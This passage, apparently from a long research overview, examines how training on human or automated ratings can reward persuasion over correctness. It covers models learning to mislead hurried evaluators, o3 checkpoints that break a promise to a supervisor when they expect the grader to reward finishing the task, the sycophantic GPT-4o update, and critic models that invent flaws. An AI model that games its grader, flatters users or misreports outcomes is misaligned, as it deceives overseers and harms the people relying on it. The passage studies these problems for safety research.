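They conclude that the missing text fully explains the reward hacking in the original run, but their results don't quite support this. When they kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something besides the missing text must have contributed to the fall. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy drops, although a reward that rises while accuracy stalls would usually count too.

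The retest showed that a model with access to the evidence learned to answer correctly under the same kind of reward. The retest didn't cover the task-specific reward model or the programs. Nobody repeated the human study either, so we don't know how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers.

### Two easy tests as a stand-in for a programmer

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics say in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

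The proxy was also closer to what the evaluators did. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This score correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

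Training can still exploit the programs where the proxy and a rater would disagree. For example, a person might notice that a program handles only small inputs when the two tests would not reveal it. In this case, the human evaluators' checks had the same weakness, since wrong programs passed three to five tests that the evaluators had written and that were not used in training.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that a program that works on easy inputs will pass most easy tests, whoever writes them. Some of the trained model's programs may also have been less wrong than the earlier model's. In one published example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed none. In another, the trained model's program passed 27% and the earlier model's passed 58%, but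 the evaluators preferred the trained model's program because the earlier model's failed their first test.

### Would more time or a stronger model help?

Time clearly limited the reading evaluators. They used all they had, and Pang and colleagues' readers, who had no time limit, did very well on the same kind of question. More time for the people who check the final answers would almost certainly lower f, but more time for the people who label the training data is less certain to help. The reward model trained on untimed verdicts, from labellers who hadn't read the whole story, produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors, 15.6 points. This is because extra care in labelling is little use to a reward model that lacks the information the labellers were checking.

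Helping raters doesn't necessarily save them time. In a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), every form of AI assistance made raters slower, and plain search results slowed them most. A rater with only three minutes would have to read less of something else to use the help.

Another option is to train models to write answers that people can check quickly. Kirchner and colleagues did this with a small model as the checker. In each round, they trained the checker to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained a larger model in two roles. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that the checker judged correct, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the checker judged correct. After several rounds, people with 45 seconds could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the larger model's solutions before this training, and more of the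 solutions were correct. Training on correctness alone produced more accurate solutions, however. The method also needs an answer key, which a developer doesn't have for the questions where persuasion is the biggest worry.

The repaired run suggests that stronger models bluff less when they have enough context to find the right answer. But they also write better arguments, and an evaluator with three minutes doesn't get better at judging them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that preference-based training pushed the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80%, a 48% increase, but also made the assistant use more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false. The study didn't measure how many wrong answers people accepted.

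### Models that act on what they believe about the grader

Like the robot hand, the 7-billion-parameter models didn't need to know anything about their evaluators. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this behavior in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took checkpoints (saved versions) from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training.

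A model that serves its grader and a model that serves its users behave identically as long as the two want the same thing. So the researchers made them disagree:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
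3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the model follows the grader, the first copy uses that style more than the second. Changing only the grader's preference wouldn't have been enough, because a model might reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Other pairs of copies give conflicting preferences to the grader and OpenAI's leadership, or to users and leadership.

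On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later checkpoints favored the grader more than earlier ones did. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Preferences changed comparatively little in pairs that didn't involve the grader, so the later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and breaking the promise let it finish the task.

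| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the big change is the drop to 9%. It kept its promise when it expected the grader to reward that, even though the documents described the leadership as caring more about the finished task.

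This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning could have changed more than the beliefs it targeted. A similar pattern appeared in two other models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

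The finding matters for persuasion because a model that acts on its beliefs about a grader might not need thousands of rewarded attempts to discover what a rater tends to miss. It could learn from a document that raters have three minutes and rarely open the sources, and adapt its answers to that. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this. The grader in their documents was automatic, no human rater judged the answers, and the experiments didn't measure false approval. A model that adapts to its grader will also give correct answers if the grader reliably rewards them, so how much persuasion this tendency produces still depends on how many wrong answers the grader approves.

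## User ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had trained the update partly on these clicks, and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users when it should have corrected or disagreed with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions.

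### What changed in the reward

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed memory and used fresher training data. OpenAI considers the thumbs signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

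These are facts about the company's own training, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports a training run that left out only the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test of its effect.

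Individually harmless changes could still add up. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.3 points higher than an agreeable one on the primary signal, and the agreeable reply scores 0.5 points higher on users' clicks. If clicks have 30% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.21 to 0.15. It still wins, by 0.195 to 0.175, if their weight rises to 35%. It also wins, by 0.21 to 0.18, if the weight stays at 30% but a memory feature makes agreement more personal and raises users' preference for it to 0.6. With both changes, the agreeable reply wins by 0.21 to 0.195, and training starts to favor agreeable replies.

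### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on its standard test sets, where it generally did well. None of the tests required for deployment tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small share of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reprinted in Khaleej Times).

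The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so its evaluators were in the same position as the users who had supplied the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups from users should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. The testers knew the company's written principles for how models should behave, and they weren't asking for advice about their own lives. Accounts conflict on what else they said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, a news site summarising the Times report, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Either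 way, the company weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder notes that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

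OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction in the feedback it collects.

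### What a user knows when she clicks

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she has stopped speaking to her sister over a forgotten birthday and asks whether that is fair. ChatGPT replies that she is right to protect her boundaries, and she clicks thumbs-up. She knows far more about the quarrel than any hired rater would. But she rates the reply before seeing how the advice works out, and her message to the model already indicates which answer she would like.

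In the toy model of approval, the true approval rate t for such a question can be lower than the false approval rate f. If she would approve 60% of replies that rightly don't take her side and 80% of replies that wrongly do, t − f is −0.2, and training on her clicks favours the wrong answer. More time to read the reply might have helped the hurried raters of stories and programs, but it would help her little.

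People seem to rate a chatbot more highly when it sides with them in a personal conflict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, those who had talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. According to the study's 2025 preprint, they rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. The experiment shows that the same replies can earn better ratings and make people less willing to repair a relationship. It measured intentions just after the chat, not what people did later, and it can't show who was right in each conflict.

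The same researchers found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

### Whether preference data reward agreement

Researchers had doubts about human ratings well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They then used these labels in a statistical model to predict which reply the human rater had chosen. A single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was among the features that raised it most, and truthfulness raised it too.

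They also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Given a user's misconception, it preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic replies, because the corrections gave no explanation and each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

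Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid, as well as how far each reply agreed with it, across three datasets of human choices. Each gap below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

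| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it concerns valid claims, where a reply should agree. But Chatbot Arena's visitors, the raters most like ChatGPT users in their situation, strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that ratings are most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistake that the reply endorses. The Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ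 in too many other ways to test it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured the effect of telling a model about its user. Across 14 models, a matching user profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible, although the experiment didn't test ChatGPT's memory feature.

### How a slight preference grows

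A small gap in the data can still have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large it is when training includes the usual penalty for drift. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies to a prompt earn one reward and all corrections another. At the optimum,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(k × gap)

where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and k measures how hard training pursues reward.

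If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the usual reward formula gives that reply a reward 0.2 higher than the correcting one. Suppose the model initially agreed with a certain false claim in 20% of its replies. With the same rater preference, training raises this to only 23% when k = 1, but to 65% when k = 10. If raters had instead chosen the correcting reply 55% of the time, training with k = 10 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

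When rewards vary within each group of replies, those that correct the user and those that agree, strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring replies than on the averages. Corrections can then become less common despite a higher average reward, because a few agreeing replies score extremely well.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On the other prompts, which were the majority, the same procedure made sycophancy less common, which may be why averages over a whole dataset often look reassuring.

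The formula also requires some initial agreement, because it multiplies the odds the model already has. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found plenty of it in three families of open models, which were given three sycophancy tests after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one of the models, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by about 12 points in a later stage that rewarded checkable answers and used no ratings.

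This is good evidence against blaming raters for all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the April update, because these models' preference training used fixed sets of comparisons, through DPO or a similar method, rather than reinforcement learning on users' clicks. OpenAI was also updating a model that had already been through all the earlier stages, so the thumbs signal could have made the new version more sycophantic even if most of the old version's sycophancy had other causes.

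### Rating after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the user has seen how the advice turned out. Waiting is slow, and letting people follow bad advice in order to collect feedback is hard to justify. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome instead.

Their main experiments took place in an online shop. A customer has to choose between three products, for example televisions, or buy nothing. She has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some cases also wants the lowest price. Only the chatbot can see the table of features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the "world model" that predicts outcomes. Training then worked as follows:

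1. The customer asks the chatbot about the products, and it answers.
2. She buys one of them or leaves.
3. The world model reports what happened, such as whether the television she bought really has 8K resolution.
4. The evaluator, who plays the same customer, compares this visit with a visit to a second shop and picks the better service, knowing both outcomes.
5. These choices train the chatbot, either through a reward model and reinforcement learning or through DPO.

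Ordinary preference-based training leaves out step 3, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just supplied most of what she knows. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are

foresight value = sum over states s of b(s | conversation) · U(s, a)

hindsight value = sum over states s of w(s) · U(s, a)

Here a is what the customer buys, and U(s, a) is how good that purchase is if the facts are s. The probability b is her belief after the conversation, and w is the world model's. The conversation can still affect a, as it should, since advice is meant to help her choose. But if the world model isn't given the conversation, nothing the chatbot says can change w. The customer's problem resembles that of the evaluator who misjudges what is missing from a log, except that she also has to predict the future.

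Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, so that a suitable one is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot falsely says that option B has 8K, and the customer becomes 95% sure of it. The foresight value of buying B is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A poorly informed world model might give B a 30% chance of having 8K, which is also wrong, but the hindsight value is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Hindsight feedback would no longer reward the lie, so even an inaccurate simulation can help. But it can still train the chatbot to repeat the world model's mistakes, such as recommending a brand that the world model overrates.

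Liang and colleagues also prove that, as hindsight covers more steps, ratings approach those of someone who has seen every consequence. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before and the reward per step varies by at most one point, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most 1.1 points with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. This assumes the outcomes shown are accurate.

### Satisfaction and true utility

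True utility in the shop is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77. The table gives results for a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

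| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Reinforcement learning on immediate ratings produced a chatbot with almost perfect customer satisfaction, but its customers scored worse on average than if they had left the shop without buying anything, which scores 0. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. In one published conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although the table didn't specify its resolution. The version trained with hindsight correctly recommended a $1,438 model.

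Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person rated the service just after deciding whether to buy, and those who bought something rated it again after learning whether the purchase met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
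| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were practically the same, but their ratings differed by more than a full point once people knew the outcome. A developer who used the immediate ratings to choose between the chatbots would have had no reason to avoid the one that most people regretted listening to.

However, the purchases weren't real, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. A language model supplied all the ratings used in training. Its choices between shops matched the majority choice of human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, which is encouraging but a small sample. Outcomes are also easy to simulate for a shop with a table of features. It is much harder to simulate what would have happened if the woman in the earlier example had phoned her sister.

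### Who writes the account of the outcome

An evaluator who sees the outcome of a choice still lacks some of the information needed to judge the advice behind it. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, and it had adjustable racks. Her hindsight covered only the product she bought, so she had no reason to mark the chatbot down for its false claim about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tested a version of hindsight that includes full information about all the options, but outside a simulation people rarely learn about the options they didn't choose.

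When Liang and colleagues replaced the larger world model with the chatbot's own underlying model, true utility with reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. The simulator therefore doesn't have to be more capable than the model it helps to train, but this doesn't show that a model can safely report on its own results, because the chatbot's influence over the simulation also matters. The researchers' argument depends on keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, and they collected the preference data before training the chatbot. Training therefore never rewarded the chatbot for describing an outcome more favourably.

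If the model being trained had also written the account of the outcome, it would have had another chance to persuade the evaluator. Suppose the model advises customers on purchases and reports how they turned out. 60% turn out well, and customers approve exactly those they believe turned out well. With honest reports, approval is 60%. If the model learns to describe half of the failures as successes, approval rises to 80% although its advice is no better. An AI agent that books a trip and then summarises how the booking went is in a similar position, unless the traveller or an independent record shows what happened.

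Having real users rate advice weeks later avoids the simulation, but the chatbot may still influence their ratings. If it has convinced a user that her sister is to blame, she may take the sister's silence as confirmation. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this could also reward the wrong behavior if the company measured satisfaction by how often people return. The sycophantic version did well on that measure in the A/B test, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that had told them they were right.

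## Critique: the evaluator also sees a report of flaws

In critique, the two-move protocol from the 2018 table, a second model comments on a chatbot's answer before a person rates it. Otherwise, the rater usually has to find the answer's faults on her own.

Developers can reward the critic for helping the evaluator or for opposing the proposer. A helping critic gets more reward when its comments make the evaluator's verdicts more accurate, or when people rate them as useful. An opposing critic's reward rises by as much as the proposer's falls, so it benefits from every rejection.

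### What each critic can gain

Take the toy evaluator from earlier, who approves 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4). Of the wrong answers she would have approved, suppose the critic gets her to reject a share d by pointing out a real flaw. Of the correct answers she would have approved, suppose it gets her to reject a share m by inventing a flaw. Then

f with critique = f·(1 − d)

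t with critique = t·(1 − m)

If d = 0.5 and m = 0.1, f falls to 0.2 and t to 0.81. The gap t − f, which is what the proposer gains from being right, rises from 0.5 to 0.61. If the critic invents more flaws, so that m = 0.3, t falls to 0.63 and the gap shrinks to 0.43, and the evaluator would have done better without the critic. With d = 0.5, the critic widens the gap only if m is below about 0.22.

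As the proposer improves, a larger share of an opposing critic's possible reward comes from inventing flaws in correct answers. If 60% of the proposer's answers are correct, the evaluator would approve 54 correct answers and 16 wrong ones out of every 100, so the critic has more than three times as many correct answers to attack as wrong ones. If 90% are correct, the figures are 81 and 4. The more easily the evaluator recognizes invented flaws, the less the critic can gain from them.

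Rewarding a helping critic for correct verdicts avoids this incentive but requires an answer key. Ratings are easier to collect, but a rater can mistake an invented flaw for a real one, just as she can mistake a wrong answer for a right one. A helping critic can also agree with the proposer, which raises t if the evaluator was wrongly doubtful and f if the critic missed a flaw.

### Flaws that models notice but don't state

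*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI of using model-written critiques to help human evaluators. The models summarised one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and critiqued such summaries. They learned both tasks from human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

Labellers then had to find as many flaws as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, while those working alone criticised 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6.

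Lower ratings could simply mean that the critiques led people to make unfounded complaints. To check this, the researchers asked some labellers to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers of these summaries judged 73% of the complaints valid when labellers worked alone and 71% when they had critiques. This is good evidence that the critiques lowered f, at least for flaws of this kind. But the writers were judging criticism of their own work, and there was no independent answer key. Saunders and colleagues concede that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

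The researchers also tested whether the model could put into words all the flaws it noticed. The model wrote two answers, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing between them. One was to keep the answer that the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw. The other was to have the model criticise both answers, have a person judge how serious each criticism was, and keep the answer with the milder criticism.

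If the model could explain every flaw it detected, choosing by critique should work at least as well as choosing by score. It worked worse on summaries, and larger models didn't close the gap. Critiques did better than scores on two artificial tasks, addition and a reading test, probably because a reliable automatic check rejected invalid critiques. The gap on summaries suggests the models had relevant knowledge that was missing from their critiques. Some of that knowledge may not have been about flaws, since a model can pick up on cues such as writing style.

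Two later results fit this picture. Kenton and colleagues trained critics with access to an answer key. The critics learned reasonably well to classify answers as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to persuade. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics' comments became more helpful during reinforcement learning, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lagged behind. Its remedy is to train that ability first, with a direct reward, and then train helpfulness.

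Saunders and colleagues placed helping and opposing critics on the same level of the complexity scale, and they also tested a simple version of the opposing kind. For pairs of honest and misleading summaries, the model wrote many critiques of each summary, and a score predicted how helpful a person would find the best one. The summary whose best critique scored higher counted as the worse of the two. This method picked the honest summary less often than the model's direct score did, no matter how many critiques it could choose from. But no person read these critiques, and small, safe complaints may have scored higher than serious ones.

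### Bugs found and bugs invented

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a helping critic with reinforcement learning. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, commented on Python code that ChatGPT had written. Its training worked as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and wrote a description of each.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
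3. Ordinary RLHF on these ratings then trained the critic.

Because of step 2, the critic's raters know in advance about at least one real flaw, unlike a normal evaluator. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known flaw. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But it reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did.

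Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and giving longer ones a larger or smaller bonus. They didn't know which balance would be best for training. In the toy model, this is a choice between raising d and keeping m low, and the better choice depends on how often the evaluator believes a false claim.

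Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments and less often added them. People were therefore useful as a filter, which supports the idea that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it.

The critic also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because reviewers with critiques saw only the answers it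 had flagged. Some of them may also have accepted invalid criticisms.

Another experiment in the same paper measured the accuracy of people's verdicts directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed the tests, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find ones that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique per solution. Still, catching more bugs doesn't necessarily lead to more correct verdicts. The researchers also didn't test whether training on critique-assisted ratings would produce a better coding model.

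### Critics for a weaker evaluator

Elasky and colleagues used much newer models and checked the evaluator's verdicts against an answer key. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and produces the next one. A program was correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid if it matched the answer key exactly. The same model played both proposer and critic, and the evaluator was always a weaker model. The evaluator could see the whole problem and answer, so the critic's advantage couldn't come from access to a hidden text.

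Besides the three setups described earlier (the answer alone, consultancy, and a full exchange between proposer and critic), the study tested a fourth, in which the evaluator saw only the answer and one comment from the critic. The proposer always defended its own answer, whereas some earlier studies made the consultant argue for an assigned side.

Their main measure is macro-F1. For one class of answers, F1 is

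F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. In the first, a hit is an approval of a correct answer, a false alarm is an approval of a wrong one, and a miss is a rejection of a correct one. In the second, a hit is a rejection of a wrong answer, a false alarm is a rejection of a correct one, and a miss is an approval of a wrong one. If 74% of answers are correct, an evaluator who approves everything gets 74% of verdicts right but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43. In the toy model, with 60% of answers correct, cutting f from 0.4 to 0.2 raises macro-F1 from 0.76 to 0.85.

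The next table compares consultancy with the full exchange. Elasky and colleagues report false approvals as a share of all answers. Dividing that figure by the share of answers that were wrong gives f.

| Proposer and critic / evaluator | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | False approval rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | about 49% → 22% |
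| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 70% → 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | about 38% → 43% |

On the first three pairings, false approvals as a share of all answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and false rejections barely changed. The last two changes in macro-F1 are too small to distinguish from zero, but a real gain of 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

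The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the wording of the evaluator's instructions. The original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and work through the code independently. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved by about 8 points and the critic's advantage shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate of that advantage. Giving the evaluator more text from the same side, by adding a second consultant with its own answer instead of a critic, made no clear difference for this pairing and made verdicts worse for the smaller Qwen pairing.

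A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of the full exchange. On the three pairings that improved, evaluators' verdicts after one critique matched their verdicts after the full exchange 94–99% of the time. With the Opus models, a single critique cost $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the full exchange.

Critics can help in different ways. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it was too sceptical, approving 65% of correct grids and 41% of wrong ones. The proposer's defence raised these figures to 96% and 70%. With a critique instead, they were 99% and 49%. So the critic helped mostly by endorsing correct answers, and it raised f slightly compared with showing the answer alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, t was already 94% with the answer alone, and the critique cut f from 64% to 30%.

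### Checking a critique or taking it on trust

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain why critics helped on three pairings and not on the other two. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the evaluator is when seeing only the answer. The evaluator must also treat the critique as a claim to check, rather than as testimony to summarise.

The first condition compares the critic with the evaluator. The critic found checking easier than solving in all five pairings, but that wasn't enough to improve results in two of them. In those two, the critic classified answers no better than the evaluator did, so the evaluator had nothing to gain from its critiques.

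When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen evaluator with the 122-billion-parameter model already serving as critic, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Verdicts after the full exchange were about as accurate as before, but the stronger evaluator was more accurate without the critic's help.

For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the evaluators' written verdicts and recorded whether each evaluator had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code on an input. These are the rates for correct verdicts:

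| Evaluator | Checked when there was no critic | Checked when there was a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

One problem was to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program accepted anything from n upwards. Without a critic, the evaluator, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked, and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the evaluator tried a case that neither the proposer nor the critic had run, with three nodes and a total of 3, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

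gpt-oss-20B handled a similar objection very differently. The proposer's program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the correct answer was 1, and the critic named this input. In its verdict, the evaluator claimed that the program had a special rule for n = 0, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

In most pairings, critics endorsed wrong answers far more often than they invented flaws. Invented flaws affected under 2% of all answers on the logic puzzles, compared with 3–11% on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false objection is harder to make plausible when several worked examples contradict it. In code, a critic can skip a line while tracing a program and produce a convincing account of a bug that doesn't exist. One critic did this, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer had pointed out the skipped line.

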